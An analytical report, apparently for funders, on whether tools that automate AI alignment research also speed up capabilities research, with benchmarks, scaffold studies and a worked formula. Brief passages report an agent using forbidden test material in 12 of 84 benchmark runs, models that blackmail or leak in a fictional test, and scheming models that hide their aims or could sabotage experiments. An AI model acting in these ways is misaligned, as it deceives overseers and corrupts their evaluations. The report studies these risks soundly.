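Chain-of-thought prompting began as a way to get better answers from existing models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked solutions before each maths question, which raised the share of school problems that the company's PaLM model solved from 18% to 57%. The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step", without any worked solutions, raised an OpenAI model's score on one arithmetic test from 18% to 79%. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length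 before answering, and other companies soon released their own reasoning models.

It is hard to say how much step-by-step prompting contributed to o1. Reasoning models also depended on large-scale reinforcement learning, and another Google team had trained models to write out intermediate steps in 2021. Still, the field went from a prompt anyone could type to a training method built on the same idea in less than three years. A funder should therefore ask whether a lab could train a new elicitation technique into its next model, even if the technique itself doesn't change any weights.

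RLHF has closer ties to safety. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person about 900 pairs of short clips and asking which clip in each pair looked better. They wanted a way to train AI on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In early 2022, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF.

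Christiano argued in early 2023 that RLHF had done little to speed up AI progress. He thought companies could get nearly the same benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and that they would have adopted RLHF anyway as models improved. Without RLHF, people might have underestimated the models for longer and then faced a more abrupt change. OpenAI's 2022 results partly support him. A version of GPT-3 trained further only to imitate people's example answers did much better than the original, though people preferred the RLHF version.

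People who think RLHF sped up capabilities research a lot point to ChatGPT, which RLHF helped make pleasant enough for millions of people to use. ChatGPT's success brought money, staff and competitors into the field, and comparisons of training methods leave out that investment. But nobody can show how the public would have reacted to a chatbot trained only by imitation, or how soon a rival would have released one trained with RLHF.

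Both sides accept that RLHF had commercial value. Few customers would pay for an agent that finds flaws in alignment proposals, so the RLHF precedent is less worrying for a narrow research tool than for one that improves a general assistant.

### Training on one kind of reasoning

When a tool includes training, its spillover depends on whether practice at one skill improves others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured this for maths by training copies of an openly available model with 14 billion weights on the same maths problems. One copy imitated step-by-step solutions from a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives their scores in percent.

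| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on maths alone raised the coding score by 11 points. Imitation improved maths almost as much, but made the model worse at coding and much worse at following instructions. The jump in planning is probably misleading, because a model that hasn't learned to answer in the expected format can fail questions it could otherwise get right. Huan and colleagues found the same broad pattern in more than 20 existing reasoning models. They also found that reinforcement learning changed a model's internal activity and choice of words less than imitation did, which may be why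 the model kept its other skills.

The LessWrong critic wanted a technique that improves one narrow skill and has no wider use. Imitation comes fairly close to improving only one skill, although science scores also rose. But anyone can use the same technique to teach a different skill. If these results hold outside maths, fine-tuning a model on examples of alignment work should improve its other skills less than giving it a training environment with a score. The conceptual-reasoning team trained its judge on expert ratings, which is closer to imitation. Using that judge to train models to argue better would probably involve reinforcement learning, so that step may be riskier than training the judge.

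Training on maths and code seems to transfer only weakly to conceptual reasoning. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, longer thinking barely helped models judge philosophical arguments, and companies probably train this skill mainly on maths and code. If transfer from conceptual reasoning to coding is equally weak, the spillover from their work would be small. However, the LessWrong critic cites models that improved on unrelated maths tests after training on logic problems. Nobody seems to have trained a model on conceptual arguments and then measured whether it got better at AI research.

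### Safety scores and general ability

A tool can raise a safety score by making a model more capable, in which case a capabilities team would want it too. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on capability benchmarks into a single score and measured how closely their results on safety benchmarks followed it. About half of the safety benchmarks followed general capability closely, including those for truthfulness and scalable oversight. Scores for bias and calibration followed it much less. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic and to have more knowledge useful for weapons.

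In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues looked at newer benchmarks for AI agents. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and compared how the models ranked on safety with how they ranked on general knowledge and science. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

In one of these benchmarks, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each is unsafe, which is similar to a monitor's job. General knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy across safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared. The second correlation had been 0.85 after the first nine models, so a study that stopped there would have reached the opposite conclusion. The benchmark's headline score was also a poor guide, because answering "unsafe" every time earned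 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results.

More capable models tended to behave worse in a test that gave them the chance to blackmail someone or leak information in a fictional scenario. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.44 across 21 models, but it shrank to −0.16 in a pool of 40. Wang and colleagues' results therefore complicate the 2024 finding, because whether a safety score correlates with capability depends on the behaviour, the scoring rule and the models in the sample.

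A funder can't infer from these correlations alone how much training a model to monitor would improve its other skills. More capable models may be better monitors even if such training adds nothing to those skills.

Anthropic's August study offers more direct evidence because it measured the same models before and after safety training. Instruction-following got worse, but general knowledge stayed flat or improved with eight of the ten reported methods, and school maths did with seven. The agents that found the methods had an incentive to avoid large drops in these scores but not to raise them. A capabilities team would have little use for most of the methods, though it might still want the scaffold used to find them.

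### Pointing an alignment scaffold at capability

Most of the August scaffold would work for any project whose results can be scored. To use it for coding, an engineer would only have to replace the safety benchmarks with coding tests, request a new literature survey, and rewrite the briefing on which failure each agent should fix and what rules apply.

Aiming it at general ability would be even easier, because the evaluator's capability check already scores every submitted model and an engineer could make those scores the target. A capabilities team would probably also drop the rule against copying a stronger model's answers, since copying is a quick way to raise many scores.

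No published experiment appears to have converted the alignment scaffold in this way, but other researchers have built similar systems for capabilities work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) provides a standard test for them. An agent has ten hours and one chip to raise a small model's score on a particular benchmark, starting from a model that has had only its initial training. The test uses four models and seven benchmarks, which cover skills such as maths, coding and giving health advice. Without further training, the models average 7.5%, while the versions their developers tuned for public use average 51.1%.

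In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, because teaching a model to answer in the right format can get them much of the way there. Some models' scores depended heavily on the agent software they ran in. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's agent software and 7.7% in an open-source alternative, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Anthropic's software and the alternative.

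By November, a purpose-built scaffold had gone well beyond the easy range. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives its agents a library of more than 300 papers on training methods. A planning agent selects promising methods, another agent proposes a change, a third carries it out, and a critic records the result. The scaffold changes only one part of the training at a time, so the critic can tell what caused an improvement. With the same underlying model, it scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for Anthropic's general coding software.

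*TrainExplorer* closely resembles the alignment scaffold, with a literature survey, repeated proposals, automatic scoring and a memory of past attempts. The survey seems useful for both alignment and capabilities research. In a smaller test, *TrainExplorer* scored 37.8% with the planning stage that uses the library and 32.5% without it. The alignment agents also did worse without their literature review, though that comparison used single runs. Safeguards against cheating would also transfer. Rank and colleagues flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for using forbidden test material 12 times in 84 runs, so a capabilities team would have good reason to want the monitors that Anthropic built for alignment research.

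Researchers can also train these habits into a model, as Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*. They built 281 practice tasks in which an agent has to train another model, and had strong models attempt them. They kept 324 sessions in which the agent worked sensibly and made a measurable improvement. Fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model on those sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's score under the same conditions.

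Safety was the second-largest category of practice tasks, at 14.6%, or about 41 tasks. Gao and colleagues did not test what the safety tasks contributed, so those tasks may have added little. The researchers also took some candidate tasks from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open software for testing models. PostTrainBench and Anthropic's safety audits both run their tests with Inspect. Software from a government safety body is therefore now among the tools used to automate capabilities research.

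Even here, transfer was uneven. The trained agent did well at improving models in science and school maths but poorly in competition maths and creative writing. Its training examples included few successful sessions on hard maths and none in which an agent used a stronger model as a teacher, a method that often produces large gains in writing. A training set drawn only from alignment projects might leave similar gaps in an agent's ability to do capabilities research.

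### Which field gains more

A capabilities team and an alignment team could gain different amounts from the same research agent. A forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated which areas of research AI would speed up tenfold soonest. Its author rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, then averaged these ratings with others from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. On every factor, a higher rating means the area is easier to speed up. The table shows the weight of each factor and the average rating for each group of areas.

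| What makes an area easier to speed up | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on whether work succeeded | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Shortage of labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than original insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little harm if the AI is scheming | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
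| Plenty of existing papers and code | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

The weighted average was 5.2 for safety and 6.5 for capabilities. Agent scaffolding scored highest, at 7.4, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.0. The author concluded that most capabilities research would speed up tenfold before most safety research did. The exception was finding better algorithms for a model's initial training, which needs so much computing power that extra labour would help less. The most promising safety areas were dangerous-capability tests, at 5.9, and AI control (keeping a possibly misaligned AI from doing harm), at 5.8.

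These ratings are one person's judgement after about a week of work, blended with the opinions of chatbots. The author says that the result is sensitive to the weights, but the weight on the shortage of labour would have to more than double before safety came out ahead. A reader who thinks that chips, rather than ideas or engineers, limit capabilities research might accept that weight, and would then expect a labour-saving agent to help safety more.

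The two groups differ most in their ratings for feedback. If tools could raise the safety areas' average feedback rating to the capabilities level, their overall average would rise to 6.4, almost closing the gap. This is a reason to fund benchmarks and practice environments ahead of more capable research agents. The author recommends both, and expects tools for automating safety research to strongly favour safety, despite a significant risk of spillover to capabilities research.

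In the comments, one researcher objected that the forecast gave too much weight to scheming, since there is a good chance that AIs of roughly human ability won't scheme. The author agreed that a better model would treat AIs that scheme and AIs that don't separately, but replied that removing scheming from the forecast entirely didn't change the conclusion.

The same commenter expected longer tasks to hamper capabilities research by making testing slower. If a model can do most week-long tasks, finding out whether a new version is better takes many weeks, unless someone finds a quick substitute for the full test. Initial training already has one, because researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. Work on making a model cheaper to run avoids the problem because the model's abilities stay the same. In other capabilities work, he expected the clear feedback that researchers now get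 to become harder to obtain.

This might not favour safety because, according to Anthropic's August study, more serious alignment failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Researchers would need many long runs to observe them, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to obtain. Both fields may lose their quick tests as models improve, and it is unclear which will lose them first.

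Another commenter suggested adding a factor for whether quantity can make up for quality. Many mediocre attacks can help researchers build defences against a misaligned AI, while mediocre ideas for initial training are of little use even in large numbers. The author agreed that this factor would favour control research and tests for dangerous capabilities. This is a good argument for tools that generate attacks or test cases in bulk, since today's models can already produce them.

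### Tool types in order of likely spillover

The table below lists spillovers from most to least likely. The order is a judgement, and the last column shows how much of it is based on measurement.

| Tool | Likely spillover | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General research scaffolds, including memory, literature search and experiment tracking | High | Fairly strong: *TrainExplorer* and Rank and colleagues compared scaffolds using the same model |
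| Training an agent to run experiments | High | Moderate: one study found a large gain, but with few safety tasks |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | Medium to high | Moderate for maths, none for alignment skills |
| Tools that judge the quality of research | Medium to high | Weak: the argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect |
| Expert ratings of conceptual arguments | Medium | Weak: the maths results suggest that imitation transfers unevenly |
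| Monitors and auditing agents | Low to medium | Weak: correlations with general ability vary with the scoring rule |
| Benchmarks for particular alignment failures | Low | Moderate: the methods they selected mostly did not raise general ability |
| Records of alignment research and detailed project proposals | Low | None beyond their narrow subject matter |

A tool's place on the list can change with how people use it. A benchmark used to test safety ranks low, but it moves up if someone turns it into practice material for a general research agent, as Gao and colleagues did. A monitor that detects cheating in any experiment should rank higher than one that detects only signs of scheming.

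It is least clear how far the gains carry over for expert ratings of arguments, but a funder could test this cheaply. The conceptual-reasoning team fine-tuned an open model with 27 billion weights, and Gao and colleagues have shown that PostTrainBench can detect improvements in models of about that size. A funder could run the full benchmark three times on the original model and three times on one trained on the ratings. Rank and colleagues estimate that chips cost up to $840 per full run, so six runs would cost up to about $5,000, plus the cost of running the agents. Scores for the same agent typically varied by one to five points between runs, so the test would detect only a fairly large effect. It would also miss any improvement in choosing what to research, because the benchmark sets the agent's goal.

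## Whether the tools would be built anyway, and how long they last

A funder is responsible for a tool's benefits and its spillover into capabilities research only until somebody else would have built the same tool. This period is the counterfactual lead, or how much earlier the tool exists because of the funding. If a lab would have released an equivalent three months later, the funding speeds up both alignment and capabilities research for about three months. Most of the tool's effects after that would have happened anyway.

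The limit is only approximate, because an early gain can help produce later ones. Forethought hopes for this kind of compounding but also describes ways the lead could shrink. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, or they may do less of some kind of work once a funder starts paying for it. Later AI may also make the tool trivially easy to reproduce. Forethought thinks the market might take a year or two to adjust, and that funders can choose areas where commercial demand is weak or where the work is hard to automate because it needs human input. A funder who demonstrates a tool's value may also persuade companies to build more like it. Forethought counts this as an advantage, but it could be a disadvantage for a tool with high spillover.

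### How far Anthropic has automated its own research

Labs are already building research tools for themselves. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, released in September 2026, rates the company's AI research tasks by how much AI contributes, using a scale devised by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

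Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic measured in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that these figures come from an index Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records, which it calls a prototype. The 26% includes tasks that a person chose and supervised, so it is not the share of research that Anthropic could do without researchers.

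The index combines alignment and capabilities research, but Anthropic published one breakdown that separates them. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. This suggests that Anthropic's safety research relies on agents more than its other research does, perhaps because large training runs use so much of the other research's computing power. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. Globaia, a secondary source, reports that the company dropped a planned outside check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

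METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, is more independent. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that these companies give it model access and usage credits. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, which sceptics had suggested as a possible explanation. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly used as an assistant, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Both estimates are very uncertain, and the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

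Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's gain may not speed up the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a survey in an Anthropic risk report, objecting to its sample size and how it framed its questions. Funders should be equally cautious when a lab's employees say how much a tool has helped them.

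To estimate a counterfactual lead, a funder has to predict this kind of progress, which even specialists find hard. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A funder who relied on that forecast would probably have overestimated the lead on a general research tool. But the benchmarks behind METR's estimate mostly cover tasks that are easy to check, so tools for conceptual work may have a longer lead than the estimate suggests.

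A tool built inside a lab also may not reach anyone else. Anthropic removed much of METR's most useful evidence from the published report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. An outside team might therefore spend a year rebuilding software that Anthropic already uses. The rebuilt tool would help independent alignment researchers and do little for Anthropic, but it could also speed up rival labs and developers of open models.

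Public data can't show whether automation has so far sped up capabilities research more than safety research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing measurements may not capture this difference. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

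### What companies will fix for commercial reasons

Some alignment problems make products worse, so companies will try to solve them. In their Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt and Stastny expect companies to work hard at making models follow instructions on fairly short tasks with checkable results, and to succeed. If the companies failed, their models would be less useful, and dangerous models would arrive later. Greenblatt and Stastny see no clear reason why outsiders should do better than companies on problems that customers notice quickly.

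Companies will also want to fix faults that visibly slow down agents doing capabilities research, including problems with checking code. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to build better review software, so a funder who paid for a general code checker would probably have it only shortly before companies built their own.

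Greenblatt and Stastny expect the incentives to be weaker for three kinds of work:

- **Conceptual questions with no reliable test.** An example is choosing an overall strategy for managing AI risk. A company could benefit from good answers, but nothing in its sales figures would tell it that the answers were bad.
- **Very long projects.** A safety researcher's job might take an AI the equivalent of several human years, with too little human involvement for anyone to notice it going off course.
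- **Tasks that depend on values.** An AI that lobbies a government for safety rules has to decide how much persuasion is acceptable, and more so if a rival's AI is using every method available.

Scheming is a harder case because a model that hides its aims looks at least as good to customers as an honest one. Selecting models for how good they look might even favour schemers. Companies may also have a reason to avoid improving some kinds of judgement. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that a model with a clear and honest understanding of the situation might tell people its developer was being reckless.

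Commercial incentives could still lead companies to solve part of the problem of training AI on hard-to-check work. Many valuable jobs involve work that is fairly hard to judge, and a company that learned to train models for them might find a method that also worked for alignment. Or it might train on easy-to-check tasks and wait for the skill to transfer, which could produce a model far more capable than safety research needs. Greenblatt and Stastny have no firm view on which is more likely. They think companies will do a reasonable fraction of the necessary work by default, but not enough. A funder who wants a long lead should therefore prefer tools for conceptual work or very long projects, even though their success is the hardest to measure.

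### How long a scaffold stays useful

A scaffold can stop being worth using even if no company copies it, because a newer model may do the same job without it. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. A team that spent a year building a scaffold for this task would have had little time to use it. Some of the improvement may have come from better general-purpose agent software, but a specialised tool would have lost its advantage either way.

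Faster AI progress shortens the time a tool stays useful. Suppose a scaffold lets today's model do what unassisted models will be able to do in six months at the current rate of progress. If progress doubles in speed, unassisted models catch up in three months, so the builders of the same scaffold have half as long to benefit from it.

Some scaffolds keep helping newer models. The ARC-AGI-3 harness that preserved a model's reasoning greatly improved the scores of both GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, Astra. *TrainExplorer* still beat general coding software in November 2026. In the controlled test of machine-learning engineering, however, human-designed workflows helped weaker models but did not clearly help strong ones. Scaffolds therefore seem more likely to stay useful if they supply things a model can't provide for itself, such as memory, data and access to experiments. Step-by-step instructions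 for doing research are likely to become outdated sooner, since later models may already follow those steps, or better ones, without being told.

### The debate over unused abilities

Elicitation tools can only bring out abilities a model already has, so their value depends on the gap between what models can do and what people get from them. In a forum debate after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, one participant guessed that this gap had stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already brought out most of the easily accessible abilities, at least on the kinds of task that companies train for. The participant thought that spending vastly more computing power on each task might match the performance of models 6 to 12 months ahead, but would be impractically expensive.

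Another participant cited a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with a bare command-line tool and 74% with a fuller scaffold. METR had also worked hard to improve agents for its own tests, and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for the labs' next round of training. The benchmark scores are from 2025, and models have since saturated that benchmark, so the scores are weak evidence of the size of the gap today.

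The opposing side thought that people consistently underestimate the gap, and that an hour spent learning to write better prompts still helped a lot. One person added that coding was a poor guide because companies had put so much effort into it, and guessed that tools for tests such as running a simulated vending business had received less than a tenth as much work. Anthropic had blamed many of Claude's mistakes in running a small shop on missing prompts and business tools. Others replied that models might be worse at such tasks, in which case frequent mistakes would not prove that they had unused abilities.

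A survey of Anthropic researchers gives some evidence for the value of software. Of seven asked about an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, four said most of their productivity gain came from Claude Code, the company's coding harness, and not from the improvement over the previous model. But this was a tiny survey of the kind METR distrusts, and it was about a commercial product with a large engineering team.

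AI models probably have more unused ability in alignment research than in coding, because companies have tried less hard to elicit it, but better scaffolds may not be enough to do so. Kirgis and colleagues' agents still made poor research decisions after changes to their scaffold, whereas light fine-tuning on expert ratings made a small model much better at judging arguments. One skeptic of scaffolds in the forum debate also accepted that reasoning models had revealed abilities that earlier training had left unused. Spending on training data may therefore improve judgement more than spending on another scaffold.

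### Why Forethought prefers datasets and short projects

Forethought reaches a similar recommendation by considering obsolescence. Its appendices give the example of earlier translation software, which deep learning made obsolete. A scaffold built around one model's weaknesses could likewise become obsolete each time a new model appears. A good dataset is less at risk because developers can use it to train or test many models. Forethought also favours projects that produce results soon, since funders can predict the next few months of AI better than the next few years.

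A benchmark stops being useful once models reach its ceiling, as they did with CORE-Bench. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index are also approaching their realistic maximum. Notes on why researchers abandoned an idea have no such ceiling, but a future model might learn good research habits elsewhere and no longer need them. A dataset that stays useful longer could also do more harm, because capabilities teams can keep training on it.

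Tests built for weaker models may stay useful for longer than expected. *AIs at the current capability level may be important* argues that researchers may keep doing safety experiments on such models long after stronger ones exist. They might not trust the strongest models, which could be scheming and might sabotage an experiment. Weaker models also need less computing power, which may become the main limit once AI does most of the research.

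The essay illustrates this with an AI researcher that uses 1,000 units of computing to plan an experiment that needs 1 million. If the researcher instead uses 10,000 units to find a way to run the experiment on a model that needs 100 times less computing, the total falls from about 1 million units to 20,000. A test environment that works well on small models could therefore stay in use for years, especially if there is good reason to expect its results to hold for larger ones.

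### Africa's advice to fund judgement

David Demitri Africa, an alignment researcher, thinks funders should stop paying for work that AI will soon do anyway. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides alignment research into four kinds of work and predicts how soon AI will automate each.

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running standard tests on a new model | Almost fully automated in 6–12 months |
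| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | No date, but slower in theory than in experiments |
| Making a vague concern precise | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | About twice as fast with AI's help, with no leap within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa thinks most research agendas are stuck on making their concerns precise. He says three of the five he considered had not yet found the right questions. As experiments become easier to run, researchers who can choose good questions become more valuable. He therefore recommends that grants support open-ended technical work and formulating questions, rather than the capacity to run experiments.

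Africa's 12-month forecast for routine work, which runs to March 2027, looks broadly right, though its date may be too early. Kirgis and colleagues found in July that agents could do all the engineering for a research project without help. But Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August, and OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with tasks lasting a few hours.

People who build tools can accept much of Africa's argument. He writes that "Tooling is good" and wants research infrastructure built now, so that people with good judgement can direct far more work. He would stop funding staff who mainly run experiments, but that is different from funding software that lets one experienced researcher supervise fifty agents. He also expects the biggest help with the two hardest kinds of work would come from better ways to check claims about alignment, which is an argument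 for the checking tools that Bowkis and colleagues want to test.

Tools for judgement could be worthwhile even if Africa is right that AI will only double the speed of making concerns precise. Suppose a project needs nine weeks to find the right question and three to run the experiments. Fully automating the experiments saves at most three weeks, while doubling the speed of finding the question saves four and a half. The labs are also already automating experiments, so investing in a tool that helps find the question is likely to speed up its arrival by more than investing in a tool that runs experiments would.

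Funders can't quickly hire more people with good research judgement, because experienced researchers are scarce. But engineers without research experience may build tools that don't help, and this concern contributed to Coordinal not getting a large grant. Demski suggests pairing engineers with established alignment researchers. The researchers would decide which judgements the tool had to support, and the engineers could leave routine execution to whatever agents the labs released next.

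## A worked calculation of when a tool that speeds both kinds of research helps

Whether a tool is worth building depends on how much it speeds up alignment research, how much it speeds up AI development, and how long its head start lasts. The calculation below shows how these factors combine. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, so it can't settle whether any particular tool should be funded.

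Suppose AI is 36 months from a danger point, at which it could overpower people despite their safeguards. At their present rate, alignment researchers would produce 36 months of work by then. A funder pays for a tool that makes these researchers 1.5 times as productive and AI development 1.2 times as fast. Somebody else would have released a similar tool 12 months later, so the head start lasts 12 months.

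In those 12 months, AI development makes 14.4 months' worth of progress. The remaining 21.6 months' worth takes 21.6 months at the ordinary pace, so the danger point arrives after 33.6 months, which is 2.4 months early. Alignment researchers produce 18 months' worth of work during the head start and 21.6 afterwards. The total, 39.6 months' worth, is 3.6 more than they would have produced without the tool, even though they have less time.

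### The formula

Let *a* be the multiplier on alignment output, *c* the multiplier on the pace of AI development, and *d* the head start in months. The tool adds d(a − 1) months of alignment work during the head start. It also brings the danger point forward by d(c − 1) months, and each lost month costs a month of work at the present rate. The overall change in alignment work is therefore:

d(a − 1) − d(c − 1) = d(a − c)

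The 36 months cancel out, so a funder doesn't need to know when the danger point will come, as long as it comes after the head start ends.

This assumes that both kinds of research return to their present speed after the head start. If everyone keeps using the tool, research stays faster whether or not anyone funded the tool early, and the gain and the loss must each be divided by *c*. In the example, the gain becomes 3 months of alignment work and the loss becomes 2 calendar months. Both shrink by the same factor, so the tool still helps or harms in the same cases.

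Some safety work gains nothing from the tool and only loses time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives examples such as reaching out to students and supporting candidates for junior political office, who may need a decade to reach an influential one. Let *s* be the share of a month's value that comes from such calendar-bound work. The net effect of the tool is:

(1 − s) × d(a − c) − s × d(c − 1)

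This is positive when:

(1 − s)a + s > c

With the example's numbers, the tool helps at s = 0.3, breaks even at s = 0.6 and does harm at s = 0.8. The table gives its net effect in months, along with the net effects of two versions of a small outside project that speeds up AI development by only 2%.

| Calendar-bound share (s) | a = 1.5, c = 1.2 | a = 1.5, c = 1.02 | a = 1.05, c = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
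| 0.3 | +1.8 | +4.0 | +0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +2.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −0.1 |

Estimating *s* by counting hours of work can easily give too low a value. In the toy example from *A note about differential technological development*, the slow problems were only a tenth of the work, but they decided whether alignment succeeded in time, so someone who believes that example should set *s* close to 1.

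### A small project is not automatically a safe one

With c = 1.02, a year's head start removes about a week of calendar time, which is a large effect for a small project. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant guessed that increasing total AI investment by 2–5%, or about $10 billion, might bring artificial general intelligence one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. A $1 million grant could have as large an effect only if it produced an idea that much larger teams copied.

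But a small project is also unlikely to make the whole alignment field 1.5 times as productive. If it manages 1.05, the sign changes at s = 0.6 again, exactly as for the large tool. The reason is clearer if we rearrange the condition:

c − 1 < (1 − s)(a − 1)

Whether the tool does more good than harm depends on how much it speeds up alignment research relative to AI development. If half of what matters takes calendar time that the tool can't shorten, the tool has to add more than twice as much to the speed of alignment research as to the speed of AI development. A modest budget reduces the possible harm, as Coefficient Giving argued about its forecasting grants, but it also reduces the possible benefit.

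The length of the head start doesn't affect the sign either, unless it differs between the two fields. If labs already have an equivalent tool in-house and independent alignment researchers don't, funding a public version might give alignment a year's head start and those labs none.

### Why the alignment speed-up is smaller than it looks

Most tools speed up only part of a job. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of them spent running experiments, and a tool runs experiments ten times as fast. The project now takes five and a half weeks, so *a* is 1.8. Even if the experiments took no time, *a* would rise only to 2.

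Partial adoption lowers the figure further. If the researchers who use the tool produce a fifth of the field's work, the whole field speeds up by a factor of 1.16. A tool that its developer truthfully advertises as giving a tenfold speed-up could therefore fail the test when *c* is 1.2, even for a funder who puts no value on calendar-bound work.

The same arithmetic limits *c*. If capabilities researchers spend most of a project waiting for chips, a tool that makes a fifth of the project ten times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.22. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny expect work on making AI trustworthy to gain more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capabilities work. If they are right, a tool that saves labour would favour alignment even if both fields had equal access to it.

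### Counting the errors that nobody catches

So far the calculation has counted every extra month of alignment work as good work. Suppose instead that using the tool makes an additional share of researchers' results wrong without anyone noticing. Those results are useless at best, and at worst each one might mislead other researchers enough to cancel out a good result. The table shows the change in alignment work for the original example, with a = 1.5, c = 1.2 and a 12-month head start.

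| Extra undetected errors | If wrong results are useless | If each also cancels a good result |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.6 months | +3.6 months |
| 10% | +1.8 months | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | −3.6 months |

At a 20% error rate, errors eliminate the whole gain in alignment work even if they are merely useless, and the loss of 2.4 calendar months remains. If the errors also cancel good results, alignment researchers would produce only 0.9 times as much reliable work as before, so the tool would do harm even without spillover.

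Nobody knows the real error rate for automated alignment research, and it surely differs between tasks. It should be lowest where people can check results by experiment or formal proof. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating this kind of work. A tool that helps people find errors can also help without making anybody faster, because it raises the share of existing work they can rely on.

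### Where the disagreements fall

No one in this debate has proposed values for these quantities. The values in the table are rough inferences from people's arguments, and some of those people would probably object to the values in their row.

| Position | Speed-ups it seems to assume | Calendar-bound share and errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and Stastny, on neglected skills | *a* well above *c* | Moderate *s*; testing catches enough errors | Helps |
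| Greenblatt and Stastny, on general usefulness | *a* close to *c* | The same | Usually harms |
| The LessWrong critic of such plans | *a* slightly above *c* | High *s*; models not yet trustworthy | Probably harms |
| The commenter who replied to Demski | *a* equal to *c* | Any *s* above zero | Harms |
| Forethought, on negotiation tools | *c* close to 1 | Almost any *s* | Helps |
| Bowkis and colleagues | *a* could be large | Errors may be common and hard to see | Depends on checking |
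| Yudkowsky and Soares | Reliable *a* below 1 | High *s* | Harms |

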